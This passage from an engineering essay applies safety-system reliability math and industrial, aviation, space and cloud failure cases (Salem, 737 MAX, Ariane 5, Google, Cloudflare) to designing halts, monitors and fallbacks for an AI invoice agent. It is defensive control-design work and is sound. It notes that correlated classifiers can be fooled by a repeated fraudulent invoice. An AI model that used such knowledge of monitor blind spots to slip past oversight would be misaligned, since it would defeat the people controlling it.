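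- Two-out-of-two fails if either channel has failed, with probability about 2λt. The average is λτ.
- Two-out-of-three fails if any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3(λt)² and the average is (λτ)².

Squaring the one-channel average gives (λτ)²/4, which underestimates the one-out-of-two result because each channel is most likely to be broken at the same point, shortly before the next test.

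For example, if λ is one failure per million hours and the channels are tested once a year, τ is 8,760 hours and λτ is 0.00876.

| Voting | Average probability of failure on demand | Result | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | λτ/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 230 demands |
| One-out-of-two | (λτ)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,000 demands |
| Two-out-of-two | λτ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 114 demands |
| Two-out-of-three | (λτ)² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 13,000 demands |

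A second channel makes the system about 170 times more reliable if either channel can trip it, but half as reliable if both must agree to trip it. A company that runs two decision points should therefore halt the agent when either one reports a fault, unless false alarms are very expensive.

The formulas leave out repair time and faults that the equipment reports itself. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the longer versions that include both, taken from IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems.

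Lundteigen and Rausand consider a one-out-of-two system with the same failure rate and yearly tests, where repairs take a month. Keeping the plant running with both channels switched off during repairs adds 1.46 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure on demand, nearly 60 times the original figure. Switching off only the broken channel adds far less, and stopping the plant adds nothing. An invoice agent that keeps paying suppliers while an engineer repairs its only decision point creates the same avoidable risk.

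Voting also can't make up for a weak part elsewhere. A safety system needs sensors to detect the problem, logic to reach a decision and a device such as a valve to act on it. When failures are rare and independent, the system's failure probability is roughly the sum of the probabilities for these three parts. If a group of three voting sensors has a failure probability of 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ and a single valve has one of 4.4 × 10⁻³, the total is about 4.5 × 10⁻³ even with perfect logic, and the sensors account for less than 2% of it. Similarly, three decision points would help little if stopping the agent depended on one server to revoke its password.

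### How often a system trips by mistake

International standards for the process industry require designers to state the maximum acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, notes that engineers often neglect this requirement and that the standards don't provide formulas for calculating the rate. Frequent spurious trips are costly, and they also create a safety problem because operators who no longer trust the protection may bypass it.

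Ye derives the missing formulas. Let s be the rate at which one channel votes for a trip by mistake, and m the average time needed to repair it. If the channels fail independently, the rates are:

- s for one-out-of-one
- 2s for one-out-of-two, since either channel can cause a trip
- 2s²m for two-out-of-two, since the other channel must fail while the faulty one is awaiting repair
- 6s²m for two-out-of-three, since there are three pairs of channels and either member of a pair can fail first.

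Suppose each channel falsely votes to trip once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years, and a repair takes 24 hours. One-out-of-two voting would cause a spurious trip about every six years, compared with every 7,900 years for two-out-of-three voting.

That gain depends on somebody noticing the false vote. If a faulty channel stays in the tripped position, two-out-of-three voting becomes one-out-of-two, because either of the remaining channels can trip the system. A table in PTQ (2024), a magazine for oil refiners, uses formulas equivalent to assuming that a false vote lasts half the test interval on average. With yearly tests, the formulas give a spurious trip about every 53 years. A governance layer should therefore report every disagreement between its decision points, including those the vote overrides. Westinghouse reactors have a lamp on the control board that flashes when the two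 trains disagree.

Figures for American nuclear reactors show how often shutdowns happen, but they don't separate spurious trips from justified ones. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* counts both automatic and manual scrams, which are sudden shutdowns. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, on the industry website NukeWorker, gives an average of 41 scrams a year over the last five full years, down from a peak of 69 in 2013. The country had 94 operating reactors in 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), so each reactor has a scram about every 2.3 years on average.

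Operators started 314 of the 774 scrams that NukeWorker has logged since 2011. Over the last five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. A needless scram can therefore mean days of lost output, yet the industry accepts a design in which losing electrical power causes one.

### When identical channels fail together

All the results so far depend on the channels failing independently. In practice, a single cause, such as a fire, a manufacturing defect or a technician repeating the same mistake, can disable several channels at once. Engineers usually model these common-cause failures by assuming that a fraction β of dangerous failures affect every channel, which adds βλτ/2 to the probability of failure on demand.

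With β at 5%, the added term is 0.05 × 0.00876/2, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The remaining 95% of failures stay independent, which slightly lowers the original term. For one-out-of-two voting, the full formula is

((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The next table applies the same 5% to spurious trips, using the earlier rates, although Ye warns that the fraction may differ between the two kinds of failure.

| Voting | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, 5% common cause | Years between spurious trips, independent | Years between spurious trips, 5% common cause |
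|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 11 | 11 |
| One-out-of-two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 | 6 |
| Two-out-of-two | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 24,000 | 230 |
| Two-out-of-three | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,900 | 220 |

A one-out-of-two system is now only 18 times more reliable than a single channel, instead of 170 times. Adding a third identical channel that can also trip the system alone would reduce the probability of failure only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, because the common-cause term doesn't change. In Lundteigen and Rausand's two-out-of-three example, β is 10% and common-cause failures account for about 87% of the total.

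Real reactors show the same pattern. NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* summarizes a study of about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995. The researchers estimated that the protection system would fail on about one demand in 45,000 if no operator intervened, and that common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of that failure probability. Nearly half of the total came from one type of circuit card, and each train had one. For reactors of another design, the NRC put the common-cause share at about 99%.

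These are estimates from a model of the system, since no one has observed 45,000 real emergencies. But in 1989, maintenance work did disable both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down. Staff found the fault before the reactor returned to power.

A more serious failure happened at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey in February 1983. During a start-up on 22 February, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. As the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* recounts, investigators concentrated on why the operator had acted and didn't discover that both breakers had failed. On 25 February, both breakers failed again, and an operator again shut the reactor down by hand.

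NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the breaker failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage relays, which open the breakers when power is lost. The trip signal worked, but the worn relays didn't respond, so de-energise-to-trip gave no protection. The spare breaker failed too because it had received the same poor maintenance.

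The remedy after Salem was to add a different mechanism for opening each breaker, rather than a third breaker of the same kind. According to NRC's *LER No. 311/83-001 and 311/82-072*, the automatic trip signal now cuts power to the undervoltage coil and also supplies power to a separate shunt trip coil, and either can open the breaker. Criterion 22 calls for this kind of diversity as far as it is practical.

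Manual trips help for a similar reason. In the Westinghouse study, allowing for operator action cut the estimated probability of failure by about 75%, mainly because the manual signal bypasses the circuit cards. An emergency button for the invoice agent should likewise bypass the governance layer's software. If the button relied on the decision point to issue the halt, a crash there would disable both the manual and automatic halts.

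### Three ways to stop a machine

Cutting the power is not always the best way to stop a machine. A heavy wheel may spin for minutes after its motor loses power, when the motor could have braked it in seconds. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* and JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050* reproduce the definitions, and these translate fairly easily to the invoice agent.

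| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately and comes to rest without control | Revoke its access to the bank at once |
| 1 | It stops under control and then loses power | Finish and record the current payment, then revoke access |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power | Stop taking invoices but stay connected to the bank |

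The manufacturer chooses a category by assessing the risks. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which explains the American version of these rules, puts emergency stops in category 1. A controlled stop is often quicker and causes less damage, but it needs a working controller. In case the controller is faulty, a designer can add a separate timer that cuts the power if the machine hasn't stopped within a few seconds.

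An AI governance layer also requires a choice between finishing the current action and stopping immediately. If the supplier database is only unavailable, finishing the current payment means nobody has to check later whether the bank received it. If the policy file has changed without approval, the payment may be going to a thief, so the company should revoke access at once and accept incomplete records. A Category 2 stop is suitable for a short pause but not for a suspected intrusion, because whoever controls the agent could start it again.

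Under IEC 60204-1, a stop command overrides a start command. The first edition of ISO's standard on emergency stops (ISO, 1996) also requires an emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode. But the stop must not interfere with equipment for freeing trapped people. The invoice company needs a similar exception for cancellations.

According to a guide to European machinery rules from NIST, the US standards institute, an emergency stop on one of several machines working together must also stop the equipment before and after it wherever continued operation could be dangerous. For example, a conveyor might keep feeding steel into a stopped press. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be a separate program that sends approved payments to the bank in batches. If only the agent were halted, that program could still send payments that the faulty layer had already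 approved.

### Why a reset must not restart the machine

The European rules also require an emergency stop to latch, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. ISO's diagram of an emergency stop shows reset and restart as separate events, with restart possible only after reset.

Suppose a worker reaches into a packing machine to free a jammed box, and a colleague presses the emergency stop button to protect her. Ten minutes later, a supervisor releases the button, unaware that she is still there. If releasing the button restarted the machine, it would crush her hand. If the machine needs a separate start command, the supervisor's mistake does no harm by itself, and somebody has another chance to look inside before the machine moves.

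A start command given before an emergency stop is dangerous. If a conveyor's switch was on when someone pressed the emergency stop button, and the conveyor resumed its previous state after the stop, it would start as soon as the button was released. The machine should therefore require a new start command after the reset.

The invoice agent needs the same separation because its earlier instructions may no longer be safe to follow. By the time a principal resets the halt, 140 invoices may be waiting, some with approvals from the altered policy file. If the reset also released the queue, the agent could pay them before anyone rechecked them. The reset should confirm only that the fault is gone, and a separate command should start new payments after the layer has rechecked the waiting invoices.

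### What the formulas can tell a governance layer

A company can make its agent depend on permits, keep the halt component separate and require a new start command without knowing a failure rate. The results of the formulas, however, are only as good as the value used for the failure rate, λ.

They work best for parts that break and stay broken until a test, such as the watchdog that signs halts. If the watchdog crashes without warning about once in 10,000 hours, testing it weekly gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.84%, and daily testing gives 0.12%. The company can estimate the crash rate from its own servers and reduce the risk by testing more often.

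Measuring how often a physical part fails takes years of observation. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a single part with two dangerous failures per million hours would, on average, pass its yearly test about 56 times before failing it. A plant with 25 such parts would find a fault about every two years. Manufacturers and regulators can learn failure rates by pooling records from many identical parts over long periods. A company with one governance layer has a much smaller sample, and each software update may make the old records irrelevant.

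Policy software also fails differently, because a programming error is present from installation and causes trouble only when a particular input arrives. The earlier rule against payments above €10,000, which doesn't work when the amount arrives as text, will pass a daily test indefinitely if every test invoice gives the amount as a number, so testing more often doesn't help. A second server running the same software would make the same mistake, so β is 100% for this kind of fault, and the formula for one-out-of-two voting gives the same result as for a single channel.

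NRC guidance on digital safety systems traces the concern about common-cause failures back to at least 1969, before computers had a large role in nuclear reactor protection. More recently, NRC staff listed ways digital systems can fail, but concluded that the list might be incomplete and unsuitable for judging how safe a system is.

The formulas for failure on demand are meant for systems that have to act less than once a year, but an AI classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "genuine" and "fraudulent", may judge 200 invoices an hour. The useful figure for a classifier is the share of harmful invoices it misses, which a company can estimate from past cases. Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful invoices. If their mistakes were independent, about 10 invoices would get past both. If they had learned from similar data, 60 might.

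The company can count the shared mistakes directly instead of guessing β. It may find that a different kind of check, such as telephoning the supplier about a new account number, catches more of the remaining 60 than a third classifier would. But the count holds only for invoices like those in the sample. If a fraudster finds an invoice that fools both classifiers and keeps sending it, the classifiers will miss a larger share even though neither has changed.

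## Aviation, where stopping is often not the safe state

An aircraft at 35,000 feet cannot become safe by stopping, as a packing machine usually can. Designers therefore build aircraft to shut off a faulty function and keep flying. For example, the autopilot switches off and the pilots or a simpler system take over. The designers then have to make sure that whoever or whatever takes over can cope, which has often proved harder than detecting the fault.

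### Landing in fog

An automatic landing system follows radio beams down to the runway. Regulators distinguish between systems by what happens after a single fault.

After a failure, a fail-passive system must disconnect without significantly changing the flight path. It must also leave the aircraft in trim, balanced so that it holds its attitude when nobody touches the controls. The pilot then lands by hand or climbs away. A fail-operational system completes the landing with the equipment that still works.

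Two autopilots that only compare their commands have to disconnect when those commands differ, just as two decision points have to halt when their decisions differ. To stay under automatic control, the aircraft needs either a third autopilot or two that each check themselves for faults.

The type of automatic landing system determines how low the aircraft may descend before the pilot must see the runway. With a fail-passive system, the pilot may have to take over at any moment, so they must see the runway by a decision height, commonly 50 feet, or climb away. An airliner on approach descends about 12 feet a second, so at that height it is roughly four seconds from the ground.

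A fail-operational landing may have no decision height. The crew instead uses an alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet. If a fault above that height removes the spare equipment, the crew normally breaks off the approach or reverts to a higher minimum. If the fault happens below it, the landing continues. European rules allow some aircraft to land this way when the pilots can see only 75 metres along the runway.

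The alert height works because it limits how long the aircraft depends on its last working autopilot. Suppose an aircraft has two self-checking autopilots, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and one fails at 200 feet. The other has to last about 20 seconds, so the chance that it also fails is 20/(3,600 × 10,000), or about one in 1.8 million. If it had to last for a ten-hour flight, the chance would be one in 1,000. The invoice company could use a similar rule: if its spare decision point fails, the layer could finish the current batch of payments but not start another.

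Designers can also remove the need to disconnect. An autopilot needs data on whether the landing gear is down and carrying weight. In one original Airbus design, it disconnected if both units supplying that data failed. Airbus added another source, so the autopilot now stays on and the aircraft can still land in low visibility. Airbus's *A330 A340 Digest of available enhancements V12* (2026) describes a wider programme to bring the older A320 and A330 families closer to the newer A350 in resilience and in the help they give crews when something goes wrong.

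### Paired computers and simpler control laws

In an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The aircraft has three primary computers and two secondary ones of a different design. Each primary computer has a command channel and a monitor channel, and both calculate, for instance, how far the rudder should move. If the two results differ by more than a set amount, the computer stops controlling the rudder and another takes over.

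Control laws are the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. When the computers lose data or equipment, they switch to a simpler law.

| Control law | What the sidestick does | What limits the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a change in the aircraft's path, and the computers work out how to move the surfaces | The computers prevent a stall, excessive speed and extreme angles |
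| Alternate | Works much the same for climbing and descending, but may control roll directly | Most limits disappear, and a stall warning replaces stall protection |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces in proportion to the stick | None, and the pilot also has to trim by hand |

Each step down in control law requires less information. Normal law can prevent a stall only with reliable data on airspeed and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. Direct law requires little more than the position of the stick. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers what happens when all of an A330's airspeed sources differ significantly. In that case, the aircraft switches to alternate law, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect.

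The emergency cancellations described earlier are a similar step down, because a layer without its supplier list can still cancel a queued payment using only the reference number.

### Three shutdowns at Taipei

On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines A330 from Shanghai landed in the rain at Taipei's Songshan airport with 87 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. All three primary computers shut down within seconds of touchdown. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' English summary, which explains how the shutdown happened.

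At touchdown, the computers switch from the flight control law to the ground control law. Each computer's command and monitor channels were out of step, and the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. If a pedal movement changes the rudder order by 20 degrees a second, two channels that read the pedal a twentieth of a second apart will differ by one degree, even though both are working. In computer 1, the difference exceeded the threshold and the computer dropped out. Control passed to computer 2 and then to computer 3, but their channels were also badly out of step, and both dropped out.

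The aircraft then lost three aids to stopping, each of which depended on the primary computers in a different way.

| Aid | What it needs | After computer 1 fails | After 1 and 2 fail | After all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels | Any one primary computer | Available | Available | Lost |
| Autobrake | Two primary computers to arm it | Available | Lost | Lost |
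| Thrust reversers | A signal from computer 1 or 3 | Available | Available | Lost |

The control surfaces still worked, under direct law, but the pilots had only the brake pedals to stop the aircraft. The captain applied full manual braking about ten seconds after touchdown and, a few seconds later, asked the first officer to help. The aircraft stopped 30 feet from the end of the runway. When the captain asked whether the autobrake was on, the aircraft was moving at 141 knots, or about 240 feet a second. If the pilots had started braking a second later, they would probably have run off the end.

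Each computer worked as designed, and shutting down one computer whose channels disagree is reasonable when two others are ready. But no computer's shutdown rule depended on how many others were still running. The first shutdown had almost no effect on the aircraft, while the third disabled the spoilers and reversers when the pilots needed them. Engineers later examined computer 1 and found no hardware fault.

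Airbus found no other case of all three computers failing at touchdown in 8.7 million flights by A330s and A340s with this type of rudder control. The two spare computers did not help at Taipei because all three failed from a common cause.

*Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, describes a triple shutdown at touchdown caused by the same fault and gives airlines until 8 October 2026 to install new software on a list of A330-941s, a newer version of the aircraft. Software updates can also introduce false alarms. In 2022, after a software change, an A350's primary computers indicated that both elevator actuators, which help control climbing and descending, were faulty. The International Federation of Airworthiness' *EASA EAD* reports that investigators traced this to incorrect instructions in the new software.

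A company with three decision points could suffer a similar loss if each one stops when its copy of the policy is more than a minute old. If the server that distributes the policy fails, all three will stop, and nobody will be able to cancel a payment. The last decision point to stop therefore needs its own rule, such as refusing new payments but still accepting cancellations.

### The 737 MAX

At Taipei, the computers halted when their functioning parts seemed to disagree. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept operating on bad data. MCAS pushes the nose down in some manoeuvres by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It makes the control column feel heavier when the pilot pulls back at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

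The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. In the summary of its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) describes what happened if that sensor gave a false high reading:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilot countered this with the electric trim switch and then released the switch.
3. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
4. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

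Each command moved the stabiliser a set amount from its current position, so repeated commands added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and includes a halt rule.

| Condition of the sensors | What MCAS does |
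|---|---|
| Both readings are marked valid and differ by 5.5 degrees or less | Keeps working |
| Both are marked valid but differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time | Switches off for the rest of the flight |
| One sensor has an electrical failure that the aircraft detects | Keeps working with the other sensor |

Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A smaller threshold would have shut MCAS down needlessly, while a larger one would have let it act on worse data. No threshold would detect the problem if both sensors had the same error.

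When the readings are close enough, the software takes the middle value of the two readings and its own previous result. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 4 degrees, the right one swings between 2 and 7, and the previous result was 4. The middle value is 4 whether the right sensor reads 2 or 7, so the faulty swing has no effect.

Continuing with one sensor after an electrical failure resembles the old design, except that the computer can identify which sensor to ignore. It has no way to choose when two conflicting readings are both marked valid. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If it happened, the new software would still limit MCAS to one command of at most 2.5 degrees.

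The old reset was dangerous because the pilot's attempt to correct the fault started the function again, like an emergency stop that restarts a machine when somebody releases the button. Under the new rule, a shutdown lasts until the end of the flight, and a warning light and a maintenance record show that it happened.

Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. Without MCAS, the 737 MAX wouldn't meet the FAA's requirements for how the controls feel in manoeuvres that pilots seldom make, but tests confirmed that its basic stall behaviour complies with the rules whether or not MCAS is working. An airline can therefore finish the flight without MCAS and repair it on the ground. In a separate directive, the FAA (2020) made the new software compulsory, along with a sensor test and a check flight.

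Boeing also added a monitor that lets the aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other's stabiliser commands. If the commands differ for a total of one second, one computer blocks the other. This monitor doesn't run while two autopilots are landing the aircraft together. Boeing made a similar exception to a new rule that disconnects the autopilot one second after a stall warning begins. The FAA justified that exception on the grounds that the landing phase is short, and that pilots are already alert and need the guidance in low visibility.

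### A shutdown in the specification

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, traces the loss to two identical units that measured the rocket's position and movement. One was active and the other was a backup. The failure developed as follows:

1. Before lift-off, software in both units aligned their instruments. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because the earlier Ariane 4 had needed it to.
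2. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can hold no value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number became too large for the backup unit to convert.
3. The conversion failed. The specification required a unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, saving the details and shutting down its processor, so the backup shut down.
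4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. The main computer couldn't switch to the backup, because the backup had already stopped.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic information, which the main computer read as flight data.
6. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.
7. The rocket turned sharply, and at 39 seconds the force of the air began to tear it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

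Lions attributes the loss of the rocket to the decision to stop the processor. The unit couldn't restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation after a shutdown was too difficult. The designers were thinking of random hardware failures, for which switching to a backup makes sense. But a programming error affects both units, so the shutdown rule stopped two computers that had nothing physically wrong with them.

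Capping the number at 32,767, a small change to the code, would probably have saved the rocket. The result would have been wrong, but nothing in flight depended on it. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and partly because they believed the values couldn't grow too large.

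The Ariane 501 inquiry recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data". The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* accordingly lists "no processor shutdown" among the changes to how the unit handles faults.

The 737 MAX shows the danger of applying this advice too broadly, since its faulty sensor kept sending data. A best-effort reading is safe only if it carries a reliable label showing how far the receiver should trust it, and the 737 MAX's sensor data was labeled valid when the reading was wrong. On Ariane 5, the main computer treated a failure report as a measurement. A governance layer would fail in the same way if its enforcement point treated an error code of 1 as an approval.

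*The Ariane Flight Failure* disputes the inquiry's emphasis, arguing that the real causes were faults in working out what Ariane 5 required and in sizing its computing system, rather than errors in the software. Some of the inquiry's own findings support this. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and later decided to simulate the units in the full system tests instead of using real ones. A realistic test could have exposed the failure before launch, regardless of the shutdown rule.

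Even so, the rule turned a harmless error into the loss of the rocket. The invoice company could repeat the mistake by halting its agent after any exception in the governance layer. A crash in the code that formats a weekly report isn't evidence that the layer has lost the ability to judge payments, so it shouldn't stop payments.

### Handing over to surprised people

Disconnecting the autopilot relies on the pilots working out what has happened in time. On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, did not, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators published their final report in 2012.

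Ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes while the aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the controls went into alternate law. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the computers no longer had reliable data, so this was the right response for them.

The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots had received no warning. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. In normal law, the computers would have prevented the stall, but alternate law had removed that protection just as an unprepared pilot took over. The speed readings were unreliable for less than a minute. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and twenty seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

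The stall warning may have added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning returned. Because people can mistake an alarm that stops for lack of data for a sign that the problem is over, a governance dashboard should show "no data" differently from "no faults".

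Restoring the autopilot has its own risks. After a disagreement, two airspeed sources may agree again while both are still wrong, which allows the crew to switch the autopilot back on. EASA's *AD 2015-0124R3* warns that the autopilot may then give inappropriate commands, such as an abrupt change of pitch. Regulators first added instructions for crews to the flight manual, then later required software that prevents crews from engaging the autopilot while the airspeed is unreliable.

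Pilots often cope. Other crews had handled a similar loss of airspeed data, and the crew at Taipei stopped in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft used the cut-out switches to disable the stabiliser motor and flew on to their destination. The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew with no earlier knowledge of the problem could deal with it. The agency issued an emergency procedure in November 2018, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

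Confusion between people can make a handover worse. On 28 December 2014, the crew of AirAsia Flight QZ8501 were dealing with a repeated fault in the system that limits rudder movement. AVweb's *Air Asia Report* says the captain gave ambiguous commands and failed to take over the controls from the first officer. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 162 people on board.

These accidents suggest that a halt should leave the person taking over with a stable situation and some time. If the governance layer halts and sends the finance manager 140 invoices, the manager has to work out what went wrong while suppliers call asking for payment. It would be better to name one person in charge, give them the halt record, and have a simple fallback handle the urgent work while they read it.

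### Switching to a simple controller

Run-time assurance hands control to software instead of a surprised person. A complex controller runs the system while a monitor watches it, and if the system gets too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes a similar arrangement for aircraft functions too complex to verify fully by conventional means.

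The complex controller might be a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Engineers don't have to prove that the network is safe if they can prove that the simple controller can recover from any state in a defined region, and that the monitor will always switch to it before the system leaves that region.

Suppose a drone must stay above a minimum height. It is descending at v metres a second, the switch takes t seconds, and the simple controller can then slow the descent by a metres per second every second. The drone loses vt metres during the switch and v²/(2a) metres while it levels out. If h is its height above the minimum, the monitor must therefore switch control before

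h = vt + v²/(2a).

If v is 50, t is 0.5 and a is 10, the drone needs 25 + 125 = 150 metres. A monitor that waited until the drone reached the minimum height would detect the violation but switch far too late to prevent it. The calculation must also allow for anything the complex controller could do before the monitor's next check, such as diving more steeply.

The proof holds only under its assumptions. If ice has made the drone heavier, the simple controller may level out more slowly than the engineers calculated. A larger margin makes the drone safer but causes more needless switches. The two controllers also shouldn't depend on the same sensor, just as a reactor's control and protection systems shouldn't.

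### A verified fallback for an AI agent

For the invoice agent, the fallback could be a short program with no language model. It would carry out the emergency actions described earlier, alerting the finance manager and cancelling queued payments that the layer had approved since the last good check. The only new payments it would make would be for a few fixed bills, such as rent, where the manager had approved the account and the amount. If its behaviour depended on five yes-or-no conditions, the company could test all 32 combinations. The fallback would need its own copy of the approved bills and its own connection to the bank.

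The monitor would also have to switch to the fallback while it could still cancel the payments. If 300 suspect payments were in the bank's queue and each cancellation took two seconds, the fallback would need ten minutes. If the bank released the money at 4 p.m., the monitor would have to act by 3.50 p.m. The queue must never hold more than T/c payments, where T is the seconds left before release and c is the seconds each cancellation takes. At 3.55 p.m., the limit would be 150, so the company would have to leave later payments for the next day's release.

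This works for invoices because the company can express the danger in accounts, amounts and deadlines. It is much harder for an agent that negotiates contracts or writes software. No simple program can finish a negotiation, so the fallback could only save the work, release any locked files and tell the other party that a person will reply. The monitor is an even bigger problem, because no measurement comparable to a drone's height shows how close an email is to misleading a customer.

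A company might use a smaller or older language model as a backup. This could keep the service running when the main model fails, but the backup would be no better proven than the main model. Nobody can test all of its possible answers, and it may misread the same email in the same way.

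## When the halt itself causes the harm

On 12 June 2025, software that Google uses to check requests crashed in every region at once, and Google's cloud services rejected valid requests from customers. Such failures can reach much further than the shutdown on Ariane 5. A checking layer that serves thousands of businesses can stop all of them together, and halted driverless cars from one company can block a city's streets.

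### A blank field at Google

A customer's program uses Google's cloud by sending it requests, for example to store a file. Service Control, Google's equivalent of a decision point, checks whether the sender has permission and whether the customer is within its quota, a limit on how much it can use. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, explains how the checks failed:

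1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The faulty part ran only in response to a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never exercised it.
2. At about 10.45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds.
3. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, couldn't handle them and crashed.
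4. It restarted, read the same fields and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Google had built an emergency switch to turn off the new check, and the engineers had applied it everywhere within about 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In a large region in the central US, the restarting copies of Service Control all requested data from the database at once and overloaded it, so full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Programs can avoid this overload by waiting a random time before each retry and waiting longer after each failure.

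According to BTW Media, Google reported no direct effect on streaming and infrastructure resources that were already in use, so the failure mainly affected new requests. Ventrata, which sells booking software, warned its customers that some payments might not be going through. Google's public status page also depended on the failed systems, and the first notice took about an hour to appear.

Google froze policy changes and promised to copy future ones around the world gradually. It also plans to make Service Control fail open, so that requests can go through when a check fails. This makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds a limit for three hours only uses some of Google's capacity. It would be a bad rule for permissions, because strangers could then reach other people's files. Google didn't distinguish between the two in its report, but it intends to split Service Control into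 separate modules, which would allow a different rule for each.

### One bad file and two kinds of failure

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model scores each request for signs that it came from a bot, and website owners can block requests with suspicious scores. The model relies on a file of features, the traits it uses to recognise bots, and Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes.

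On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. It normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the oversized file went to every machine in the network. Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles requests, and Cloudflare (2025) describes how the two versions responded.

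| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the file | The program crashed | It carried on without working scores |
| Effect on requests | Error pages for all traffic that needed the bot check | A bot score of zero for everything |
| Who suffered | Every visitor to the affected sites | Visitors to sites that blocked bots |
| Visible sign | A surge of errors | No errors from the proxy |

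The new proxy failed closed, while the old one failed silently by giving visitors a bot score of zero. Sites with blocking rules took zero as a sign of a bot and turned away real people. If the software had assigned a high score instead, the same fault would have let every bot in. The old proxy did less damage this time, partly because many customers didn't use the scores, but customers who relied on them saw no error explaining why visitors were disappearing.

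At 1.05 p.m. during the outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved a storage service and Access, which controls logins to customers' applications, back to the old proxy. The old proxy was failing silently by producing faulty bot scores, and the engineers accepted this to get logins working. They kept the login check. While Access was failing, nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it.

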